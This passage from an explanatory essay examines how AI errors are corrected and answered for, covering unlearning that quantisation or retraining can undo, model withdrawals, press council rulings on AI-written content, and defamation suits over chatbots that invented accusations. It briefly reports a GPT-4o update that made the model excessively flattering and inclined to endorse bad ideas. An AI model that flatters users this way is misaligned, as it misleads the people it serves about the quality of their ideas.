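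A model can also appear to forget something that its weights still contain. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues stored the weights of unlearned models less precisely, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this change and 83% after it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts left out of the retraining. Methods may have improved since, but a company that says its model has forgotten something should have to show that the model passes tests like these.

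Even perfect unlearning would be a poor substitute for retraction. To make a model forget the superconductor claim, a company would have to choose which texts to erase. If it erased only the paper, the model could still learn the claim from news stories, but erasing everything about the claim would also remove the criticism and the retraction notice, and the model could not warn a user who gave it an old copy of the paper. Journals keep retracted papers visible so that people can recognise them. Unlearning resembles deleting a news article and suits similar cases, such as private information that nobody should be able to retrieve.

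### Withdrawing a model

A company can withdraw a whole model when its faults are too widespread to fix one at a time. In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to help researchers. Users soon showed that it produced nonsense in a confident tone and made up papers, some attributed to real scientists. Meta took the demonstration down after about three days. This was unusually close to a retraction, since ordinary users lost access to the unreliable system but Meta left the model available for researchers to examine.

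OpenAI similarly withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering and inclined to endorse bad ideas. The company restored an earlier version within days and published two explanations of what had gone wrong. Because the explanations were general, users could learn that the version was faulty but not which pieces of advice to distrust. A retraction notice has less of this problem because it is attached to the one text it concerns.

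Withdrawing a faulty chatbot version is more like a batch retraction than the retraction of a single paper. In both cases, the process that produced the texts was at fault, and some of the texts are fine. A journal can offer to review innocent authors' papers again, but nobody could review millions of chatbot answers. The company could at least publish a notice that identifies and dates the version, as a correction record would, and describes the kinds of question it answered badly. Without one, users could easily mistake the withdrawal for a routine retirement, since AI companies regularly retire sound models to save money or make way for new ones.

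The company should also keep the withdrawn model so that investigators can test whether it gave an answer that someone complains about. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of each of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly for research and partly because it is unsure whether models have interests. Withdrawal hardly works for models whose weights anyone can download, though they are easy to preserve. Meta could close Galactica's website but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, which could still generate papers that no scientist had written.

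## Press councils and the judgement of readers

Journals usually decide for themselves whether to retract a faulty paper, as companies do when withdrawing a faulty model. Press councils instead have outsiders judge a publication's work, but most can impose little beyond publicity, so their influence depends on whether readers notice a ruling and blame the right party.

### From complaint to published ruling

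Anyone can complain to IPSO about a significant inaccuracy, but a complaint about privacy normally has to come from the person affected. Staff first reject complaints that fall outside IPSO's remit or show no possible breach of the code. They send the rest to the publication, which can try to settle with the complainant. If that fails, staff question both sides in writing, and then the Complaints Committee, which has no serving editors, decides the complaint. The Committee can order an adjudication, which is a full account of the complaint and the Committee's reasons. The current code from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) requires the publication to print it in full. IPSO receives thousands of complaints a year and upholds a few dozen.

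The German press council, the Deutscher Presserat, also accepts complaints from anyone. Associations of publishers and journalists run it. Its committees issue a notice for a minor breach, a disapproval for a more serious one and a reprimand for the worst. Newspapers are expected to print reprimands, though the council keeps some non-public to protect people in the story. In 2023, 1,850 people complained and the council issued 73 reprimands. Deutscher Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2024* records a clear rise in complaints the following year and 86 reprimands, the most ever.

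At its meetings in March 2026 the council dealt with 136 complaints, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026).

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Reprimand | 19 |
| Disapproval | 32 |
| Notice | 36 |
| Justified, but no measure | 1 |
| Unfounded | 39 |
| Impossible to clarify | 1 |
| Objections and reopened cases | 8 |

The committees therefore found against the publication in 88 cases, or 65%. They look much stricter than IPSO's at least partly because staff had already removed the hopeless complaints. The rate also depends on which complaints are counted. The Schweizer Presserat (2026), the Swiss press council, received 178 complaints in 2025 and upheld 20 wholly or partly. That is a quarter of the 80 complaints it decided that year, but 44% of the 45 it examined in full.

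### Voluntary councils and their critics

Membership of IPSO is voluntary, and the Financial Times, The Guardian and The Independent do not belong to it, according to *Fragmentation of press regulation*, Oxford University Press's supplement to a media law textbook. A reader who objected to Ricardo Hausmann's AI-condensed column in the Financial Times could therefore have complained only to the newspaper. Critics also doubt IPSO's independence, because a company run by press representatives sets its budget and publishers must agree to any change in the code. The campaign group Hacked Off considers IPSO little better than the discredited council it replaced.

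A member that dislikes a ruling can also leave. The broadcaster BNNVARA suspended its cooperation with the Dutch press council, the Raad voor de Journalistiek, over a ruling about its investigative programme Zembla, and talks in 2021 failed to bring it back, according to the council's *Jaarverslag 2021* (2024). The council's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2025) describes a dispute two years later over whether the broadcaster was under pressure to rejoin.

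Other publishers stay under a press council's jurisdiction but ignore its rulings. Two of the outlets that the Swiss council criticised in 2025, Basel Aktuell and 24 heures, never published the summary of its decision that the code requires. In Austria, the news site oe24.at had accepted the press council's jurisdiction but took no part in a case about its headline falsely suggesting a comeback by the racing driver Michael Schumacher. In its ruling, *Selbständiges Verfahren aufgrund einer Mitteilung eines Lesers* (2025), the Österreichischer Presserat found a breach and asked the site to publish the decision voluntarily.

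Publishers reply that the alternative is state control of the press. Britain came close to testing this after journalists hacked people's phones. A public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson proposed that an official body should decide whether a press regulator was good enough. Parliament then passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to push newspapers to join an approved regulator. A newspaper outside one might have had to pay its own legal costs even after winning a libel case, and those costs can exceed £1 million. The official body approved a smaller regulator, Impress, in 2016, but the large publishers refused to join it. No government ever brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

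The publishers were right about section 40, which could have punished a newspaper for an accurate report about a criminal. But their argument is weaker against a law that only requires outlets to publish a press council's rulings. Denmark's press council is established by statute and chaired by a judge, and a publisher that refuses to print its ruling can be fined. Denmark still has one of the freest presses in the world. A similar law would have made the two Swiss outlets publish the rulings against them without letting a minister decide what was true.

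### What councils require of publishers that use AI

The councils agree that the publisher is responsible. The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) leaves editorial responsibility with the publication whatever tools it uses, and requires humans to check AI-generated material. Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) announced that the preamble to the German code has a new sentence making publishers responsible for artificially generated content too. IPSO has not written separate rules. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, its standards policy officer, Steigenberger, explains that the existing code applies and that responsibility always rests with the publisher.

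Impress (2025) gives the most detailed advice and suggests treating an AI tool as an unverified anonymous source. The comparison is useful because journalists already know not to print an anonymous tip without confirming it. Impress also wants publishers to ask freelancers whether they used AI.

The councils differ more on what readers should be told.

| Council | AI-generated text | AI-generated images | Status |
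|---|---|---|---|
| Press Council of South Africa, 2023 | Indicate clearly when AI helped to generate an item | Same rule as for text | Advice, and nobody can base a complaint on it |
| Deutscher Presserat, 2024 | No label required | Mark as symbolic images | Applied through the press code |
| Impress, 2025 | Label according to how significant the AI's contribution was | Label prominently, and avoid photorealistic images of real people or events | Advice, though the code itself requires human review |
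| IPSO, 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Existing code on accuracy applies |

The German council argues against labelling text on the grounds that the tools used to write an article make no difference to whether it breaks the code. A false figure, for example, is equally false whoever wrote it. This argument works well for a council, which has to judge what was published and often cannot find out how it was written, but it is less convincing for opinion columns.

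In June 2026, two German newspapers enforced rules stricter than the press council's. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that Tagesspiegel removed several columns by Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former editor-in-chief, who admitted that he had used AI and should have disclosed it. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted a guest column by Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, for a similar reason. Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, mocked that decision in a column he had an AI system write. Under the council's published position, the missing labels alone would not have breached its code. However, the EU's labelling duty has since come into force for AI-generated text that nobody has properly reviewed.

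Impress suggests that a byline could name the journalist or editor who oversaw the AI system. This would be better than a label that says only "AI generated", because it would tell readers both that AI was used and whom they can question.

Britain's rules may change. The law firm Wiggin expected AI to receive attention in a public consultation on the Editors' Code that closed in April 2026. Wiggin quotes IPSO's view that "people not technology should make the final decisions".

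### Rulings on AI-generated material

In December 2023 the German council reprimanded the magazine Lisa over a special issue of 99 pasta recipes. AI had generated the recipes and the pictures of the dishes. Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) explains that the unlabelled pictures misled readers and breached guideline 2.2, which requires publications to identify symbolic illustrations. The council found no breach in the recipes because AI-generated text needs no label.

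That distinction is hard to defend for a cookery magazine. A recipe implies that somebody cooked the dish, just as a photograph does, and a reader who follows an untested recipe can waste an evening and the ingredients. The council would have done better to ask whether anyone at the magazine had tried the recipes.

The French press council, the CDJM, issued its first opinion on AI in July 2025. *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* (Blocman, 2025) reports that the gaming site Jeuxvideo.com had illustrated an article about young people's punctuality with an AI-generated picture of Apple's late co-founder, Steve Jobs, his face contorted with anger. After the council contacted the site, it added a notice that AI had generated the image. The council still found a breach of the duty of accuracy, because many readers may miss a caption or credit. It rejected a second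 complaint, that the picture violated Jobs's dignity.

The French position is stricter than the German one, under which a clear label would normally have been enough. The French rule seems too strict for this picture, since few readers would have taken it as evidence of what Jobs thought about punctuality. It makes more sense for a realistic picture of a riot or a politician, which people may share without the caption. The CDJM published its opinion but imposed no penalty.

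The clearest case so far is the German council's reprimand of business-insider.de in March 2026. The site had published a first-person account of working from home with a toddler. The named author, presented as a woman, was an AI system. The site later deleted the article. The council found serious breaches of its code's duties of care (clause 2) and correction (clause 3), and a breach of the duty of truthfulness (clause 1). The council did not explain the finding on correction in its summary, but deleting a false account without telling readers would be an obvious reason.

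This ruling shows that a council can condemn deceptive AI text without a labelling rule. The article claimed that a particular mother had felt fulfilled but lonely, but she did not exist. The EU's exception for reviewed text could cover a personal essay like this one, so in this case the press code protects readers better than the law.

Press council rulings on AI are still rare. The Swiss council published guidance in early 2024, but by the time of its report on 2025 it had received no complaints about the misuse of AI. Journalists may be using AI carefully, or readers may not have noticed the misuse. Councils mostly act on complaints, so they are unlikely to examine misuse that readers miss.

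### When the error comes from a supplier

A recent case that did not involve AI suggests how councils might treat a publisher that blames its software. The Austrian newspaper Kurier published an interview with Clint Eastwood that a freelancer had assembled from his old statements. None of the quotations was invented, but the interview had never taken place in that form. The newspaper's lawyer argued that Kurier could not have expected an experienced journalist to do this. The *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025* records that the press council saw no need to decide whether the editors could have known. The council held the newspaper responsible for its freelancer's work, since otherwise every publisher could shift the blame in this way.

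The Swiss council makes an exception for news agencies, and its settled practice lets newsrooms use professional agencies' reports unchecked. The website tio.ch published an agency report that Hamas had accused Israel of stealing the bodies of 80 Palestinians and removing their organs. The council thought the editors should have been more alert but did not reprimand them, because of this practice. It also declined to judge the agency, which had had no chance to defend itself because the complaint did not name it. The council therefore held nobody responsible for publishing the allegation unchecked. In the case of the counterfeit hair straighteners, IPSO avoided that result by holding the newspaper responsible for the agency's copy.

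A council should not extend the Swiss exception to AI suppliers. Newsrooms trust an agency because its journalists are supposed to have checked the report, and an AI company makes no comparable promise about each sentence its system generates.

### A family that The Telegraph could not verify

On 25 May 2025 The Telegraph, a British newspaper, published an article on its website about a couple with an income of £345,000 who could no longer afford five holidays because their children's school fees had risen. It named the couple and included photographs supposedly of the family. Several readers doubted that the family existed. Ian Fraser, whom IPSO chose as lead complainant, traced the photographs to picture agencies and dated them to 2012 and 2014. He also found it implausible that such a family would object to paying its gardener another £15 a year.

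The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours, before it knew of Fraser's complaint. On 18 June it apologised for using stock photographs and admitted it had been unable to verify the details. It denied public speculation that AI had created the story. The newspaper told IPSO it had interviewed nine people and that the problem came from a failure to make checks before publication. But when IPSO asked how the article came to be published, the newspaper declined to say, because its internal investigations were confidential.

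IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), published on 2 March, upheld the complaint. The Complaints Committee could identify only two definite errors, the photographs and the gardener's pay, which the newspaper attributed to a subediting mistake. But it found the whole article significantly inaccurate, because the newspaper had lost confidence in it and no evidence supported the family's existence. The newspaper had produced no evidence of adequate checks, so the Committee found a serious failure to take care under Clause 1(i).

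The apology breached Clause 1(ii), on corrections, because a correction has to give the right version and the newspaper did not have one. The Committee therefore ordered the newspaper to publish an adjudication as a separate article, linked from the apology and, for 24 hours, from the top half of its homepage.

The ruling does not establish that someone invented the family, and it makes no finding about AI. The newspaper's explanation of the gardener's pay even implies that somebody gave the journalist a figure. A dishonest source, a careless writer or an AI system could each have produced much the same article, and the Committee had too little information to tell which did.

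IPSO could reach a decision because its code requires publishers to show that they took care. A code that required the complainant to prove AI use would have failed Fraser and rewarded the newspaper for staying silent. But readers still do not know what went wrong, and other newsrooms cannot learn how to avoid the same mistake. IPSO can demand documents and record interviews with journalists in a separate standards investigation, but as of June 2022 it had never used this power, according to Oxford University Press.

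Councils are better at checking what appeared on a page. Germany's council, for example, found that stern.de had only changed the publication date of a misleading article about a tourist whom American border officials had turned away. The site had not corrected or removed the article, although it had said otherwise.

Better records would help a council investigate further. Impress advises journalists who use AI on controversial material to note the time, the tool, the prompt and the person who approved the result. A publisher that kept such notes for all its AI use, along with ordinary interview notes, could support a denial like The Telegraph's with evidence. The Editors' Code should require these records, because a publisher with something to hide will not follow voluntary advice.

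The same case also suggests councils do not need a special theory of AI images. The Telegraph's photographs were real, but they showed the wrong people. The Österreichischer Presserat (2026) applied the rule about symbolic images to an ordinary stock photograph of an empty city centre that July. In both cases the picture appeared to document something it did not.

### Whom people blame for an AI system's mistakes

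Readers can learn who is to blame for an error from a press council's ruling on a newspaper's homepage. Users of an AI assistant get no such ruling when it misreports the news, and many seem likely to blame the news outlet.

The largest study of such errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

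| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sourcing | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |
| At least one significant problem, Gemini only | 76% |

Sourcing was the most common problem behind the 45% figure and largely explains Gemini's poor result. The figure does not mean that nearly half of the answers were false. The journalists also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and companies have since replaced the models. But a wrong source matters for attributing responsibility even when the fact is right, because people then complain to the wrong organisation.

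The BBC published a survey of British adults alongside the study. Just over a third trusted AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. People held AI companies responsible for errors, but many held the news provider responsible too. About two in five said an error in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less. People may not react as they predict, but their answers suggest that the BBC had good reason to worry when Apple's summary service put out a false report of a suicide under the BBC's name.

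People are less forgiving when a person chose to use the AI system. In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), Earp and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful text with or without a language model. British participants blamed the person more for harmful text written with a model than without one. In most of the countries, training the model on the user's own earlier writing made no significant difference to blame, although it earned the user more credit for helpful text.

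The British result is encouraging for press councils. If a newspaper blames AI for what it published, readers may blame the newspaper more for having used AI at all. But the experiment described individuals, and readers may judge a large newsroom differently.

### What a label does to trust

If readers are supposed to judge AI text for themselves, they need to know what a label means. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that an AI system had written the whole article without supervision.

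A careful newspaper could therefore lose trust by labelling an article that an editor had thoroughly checked. Toff and Simon's *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025) found a similar effect among 1,483 Americans, who trusted news less when it carried an AI label but did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. The effect occurred mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article listed the sources the AI system had used.

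These experiments measured first reactions to a few articles, and people may respond differently once labels are common. For now, the results support Impress's suggestion of naming the supervising journalist. A label that identifies the sources and the person who checked them corrects the assumption that nobody was in charge and gives a press council something to verify.

### A press council for AI companies

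No industry-wide body like a press council appears to hear complaints about chatbots' answers. Creating one would be easier in some ways than creating IPSO, because a handful of companies provide most of the popular chatbots. But the council would depend heavily on each of them, and if one large company left, as BNNVARA did, it would lose much of its work and budget.

Newspapers joined IPSO partly to avoid something worse, and AI companies would need a comparable reason to join a council. The prospect of fewer court cases might be one. The Dutch council's complaint form, *Klachtformulier* (Raad voor de Journalistiek, 2026), warns complainants that choosing the council means not going to court. An AI company facing claims for damages might pay for a similar arrangement. This would be fair to complainants only if the council decided cases quickly, but the Swiss council now takes a year and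 a half on average.

A council could also rule on companies that refused to join. The Austrian council publishes opinions about krone.at, whose owner does not accept its jurisdiction, but journalists from the newspaper have still defended an article before it. According to the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, a Belgian court decided that the Flemish press council could publish its opinion of a non-professional journalist online because the council has freedom of expression too. An AI council could test a non-member's chatbot and publish the results, but it could not make the company hand over its records.

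The code would have to differ from a newspaper's, because IPSO asks whether a publisher took care over an article, and an AI company does not examine each answer before the user sees it. The code could require the company to test its chatbot for damaging falsehoods before release, act on a specific complaint by a deadline, and keep enough information to investigate. It should also prohibit attributing claims to news outlets that did not make them. The EBU and BBC published a toolkit with their study that describes good answers to news questions and common faults, which could serve as a first draft. AI companies would want a say in the final version, but critics of self-regulation would not want to repeat the example of Britain's press code, which is written by a committee on which editors hold ten of the fifteen seats.

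The hardest question is what counts as a complaint about an answer that only one person saw. Suppose a customer tells the builder from the Swedish example that a chatbot has called him a convicted fraudster. He has a screenshot, which could be fake, and the chatbot may answer differently when he tries it himself. The council could proceed as follows:

- The customer gives permission for the company to find the conversation and confirm what the chatbot wrote.
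- The council asks the same question many times, in different wordings, to see whether the accusation recurs.
- The company shows when it first learned of the problem and what it did.
- The council decides whether the company took reasonable care, and checks later that its remedy works.

The second step would give an AI council an advantage over IPSO, which could not repeat the process that produced The Telegraph's article. If the accusation never recurred, the council could still uphold the complaint based on the saved conversation, since a builder can lose a job if even one customer reads the accusation. If there was no saved conversation either, the council would probably have to reject the complaint.

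The council would also need rules about who may complain. *Jaarverslag 2022* (Raad voor de Journalistiek, 2023) describes the Flemish council's approach as a middle course between councils that accept any complaint about any article and those that require the article to be about the complainant. An AI council could let people complain about any damaging falsehood concerning themselves, and let news outlets complain about claims wrongly attributed to them. Everyone else could complain about recurring errors. This would exclude trivial one-off mistakes but still allow a complaint from a resident who is repeatedly given the wrong date for the closure of the town's swimming pool.

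Even so, an AI council could receive more complaints than it can handle. The Swiss council settled 126 in 2025 and ended the year with 162 pending. It now charges private individuals 100 francs for a first complaint and gives most people 20 days to file, instead of three months. AI may increase the number of complaints by making them easier to write, and IPSO's *News & analysis* already includes a complaints officer's article about complainants who use language models. The Australian Press Council is testing AI to help handle complaints, but its staff and members still make every decision. An AI council could save more time by grouping similar complaints under a lead complainant, as IPSO did with Fraser.

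Meta's Oversight Board already does part of this job. Meta set it up and funds it through a trust, and its outside members make binding decisions on whether individual posts stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2024 it ruled on explicit AI-generated images of two public figures. But it reviews how Meta treats posts, mostly from users, and does not hear complaints about false answers from Meta's chatbot.

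Press councils could begin with chatbots that newspapers run themselves. A German newspaper is already a council member, with a code, an editor and a promise to take responsibility for artificially generated content. If its chatbot told a reader that a swimming pool will close but left out a condition about a buyer, the council would first have to decide whether an answer that one reader saw is an editorial contribution.

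## Publisher liability in court

A chatbot answer that only one reader saw would be less trouble for a court than for a press council, because defamation law counts a false statement as published once it reaches one person other than its subject. Courts can also award damages, order a company to hand over its records and forbid it to repeat a claim. So far they have seldom ruled on text that an AI system wrote. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese company that sells reputation services, reviewed five disputes up to 15 November 2026 and found none in which a court had ordered an AI company to pay damages.

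### What a plaintiff has to prove

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's memo *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a plaintiff in an American defamation case must show that the defendant published a statement to a third party, that it was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

Jokes and obvious exaggerations are not statements of fact. AEI, an American think tank, cites the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim against Hustler magazine. Hustler had printed a parody advertisement suggesting that he preached drunk and had sex with his mother, and the jury decided that no reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI has used the same rule to defend an answer from ChatGPT.

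The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that it acted out of spite. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

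### Publishers, distributors and platforms

A newspaper is a publisher and is legally responsible for everything it prints, including agency copy and readers' letters, because it chose to print them. A bookshop is a distributor and cannot read every book it sells, so it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory.

American courts had trouble fitting early internet companies into these categories. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared in its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated users' posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prohibits treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another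 information content provider". An appeals court decided the following year that this ruled out distributor liability too. An American platform can therefore usually leave a defamatory post online even after its victim complains, though the user who wrote it remains liable. In the EU, by contrast, a host that learns of illegal content must act promptly or lose its protection.

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a sentence seems to fit that definition. The company can reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, and that a search engine is protected when it displays an excerpt from a web page. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out similar arguments that an AI company does not publish its chatbot's output, because the chatbot is a drafting tool like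 a word processor and the user helps to create each answer by writing the prompt.

The company's case is strongest when its model closely paraphrases a false web page, because someone else provided the falsehood. It is weak when the model invents a criminal conviction, because the falsehood has no other source. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled, and no court in the cases below has resolved it.

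### A radio host and an invented accusation

In 2023 an American journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's chief financial officer and was accused of embezzling its money. Walters had never held that job, and the complaint contained no such accusation.

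Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 the judge, Tracie Cason, denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons (Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). She decided the case for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that she gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own for OpenAI to win.

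Cason's first reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI's terms warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not read the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and he had the real complaint to compare. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he admitted he had not believed it.

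Walters also failed to prove fault. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. Cason refused to treat releasing a system that sometimes fabricates information as negligence in itself.

Finally, Walters testified that the answer, which Riehl never published, had done him no actual damage. Cason held that Walters could not recover presumed or punitive damages either.

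Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling protects AI companies. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, takes it to mean that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that readers would treat the answer as fact. Quinn Emanuel reads it more narrowly, as a decision about a sceptical journalist who had the original document in front of him. The narrower reading fits the facts better. A homeowner who asks a chatbot about the builder from the Swedish example has no court file to check the answer against, may never have caught the chatbot in an error, and would see only a general disclaimer.

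Nobody appears to have reported an appeal. A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but companies cite it because few other courts have examined evidence in a case like this.

### Google's summary of two German publishers

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries at the top of search results. In January 2026, when people typed the name of the German publisher Verlagshaus24 into Google, it could suggest adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. According to the summary, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions, changed its name to avoid being identified and withheld digital content that people had paid for. A summary six days later also described unexpected invoices after supposed telephone calls. The AI system had apparently confused the publisher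 with other companies.

Lawyers for Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers used emails and a printout of the results page to prove what Google had displayed. The official German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026) reproduces the two temporary summaries in full, giving them a fixed record that chatbot answers usually lack.

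German law distinguishes between someone who makes a statement and someone who helps others spread it. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and therefore had to act only on obvious violations. The judges instead treated the summary as Google's own statement. The AI system had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and had added advice for customers. It had connected the publishers with companies when none of the linked pages did so, and the article it cited did not mention them. Google had also chosen to offer the system and was the only party that could influence how it worked.

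Google relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, which had limited liability for search results and suggested search terms. That court had reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that no search engine could check every page it finds. The Munich judges replied that people can search without an AI summary, and that Google could compare its summary with the few pages it links to without contacting the people who wrote them.

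The summary itself contained no warning, although some accounts, such as Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), describe the court as rejecting a disclaimer. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and could have followed the links. The judges compared users who read only the summary to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects the impression. The judges added that the summaries would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. A clear warning within the summary would make the case harder to decide, but this last argument would still apply.

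The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to withdraw a false statement that took some effort to disprove. Such a lack of remedy resembles the responsibility gap Matthias described, but the judges closed it without asking whether anyone was to blame. Vetrugno (2026) wrote in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was not.

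Two features of German law made the publishers' case much easier than Walters's. A court can order a defendant to stop making a false statement without finding the defendant at fault, so the publishers didn't have to show what Google's employees knew. And a defendant who repeats a factual claim that damages someone's reputation has to prove that it is true. Google offered complaints from anonymous customer reviews, which the judges considered insufficient. The judges rejected the publishers' request on one point because the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google.

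Google also invoked freedom of expression. The judges accepted that a foreign company can invoke it in principle, but gave the argument less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. They did not rule that AI-generated text is unprotected.

Google said it would appeal and noted that the decision was not final. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* predicts that the case will go to the Federal Court of Justice, but German procedure does not allow that for a preliminary injunction. The Munich Higher Regional Court would hear the appeal, and only a separate lawsuit over the main claim could reach the Federal Court of Justice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force, and no appeal ruling seems to have followed.

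### What the Delaware court left open

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 outputs of its AI tools from August to October 2025. He alleges that they contained false claims about him, including that he had committed sexual assault, had been convicted of violating a restraining order and had shot a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of a Delaware court denied Google's request to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

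At this stage an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is especially low because the claim only has to be possible. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google's AI tools produced the outputs as alleged, who read them, or whether anyone at Google was at fault.

Starbuck said a Google chatbot had reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the chatbot on this point while claiming that everything else it said was false. Adams replied that the chatbot might have been right. That possibility was enough for the case to proceed, but the figure would be weak evidence at trial unless Google's own records confirmed it, because chatbots can invent numbers as well as criminal convictions. Starbuck also described two people who had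 asked him about accusations they had read, and Adams did not require him to name them yet.

The plaintiff's evidence of actual malice includes letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received before any of the 22 outputs appeared. A plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for a publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Google argued that its lawyers were not those people. Adams would not assume this, because creating and managing an AI tool takes a team. She also could not tell whether the letters had identified the same falsehoods as the outputs, because neither side had given her copies.

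Google relied on Walters's defeat, but Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled only after seeing evidence about the disclaimers and how Riehl used ChatGPT. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers without knowing what they said or who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require the recipient of a statement to have believed it, so an admission like Riehl's would not be decisive there.

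Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230. The case could still end as Walters's did, since he also survived a motion to dismiss. It could also end without a ruling, as Starbuck's similar case against Meta did. That case settled in August 2025, and Meta agreed to take him on as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

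### A solar company and a coach

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has some of the evidence that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, the sources Google listed did not support this statement, and customers cancelled contracts after seeing it. Quinn Emanuel reports that the company has documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and is seeking between $110 million and $210 million.

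These facts would make it hard for Google to repeat OpenAI's defence. The summary was available to the general public, the list of sources made it look reliable, and a customer who cancels a contract has evidently taken the accusation seriously. If the court treats Wolf River as a private company, Wolf River would have to prove negligence instead of actual malice. It would still need to connect the much larger sum it claims to the summary. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late. That decision did not concern defamation, and 報新聞 found no ruling on the main issues by mid-November.

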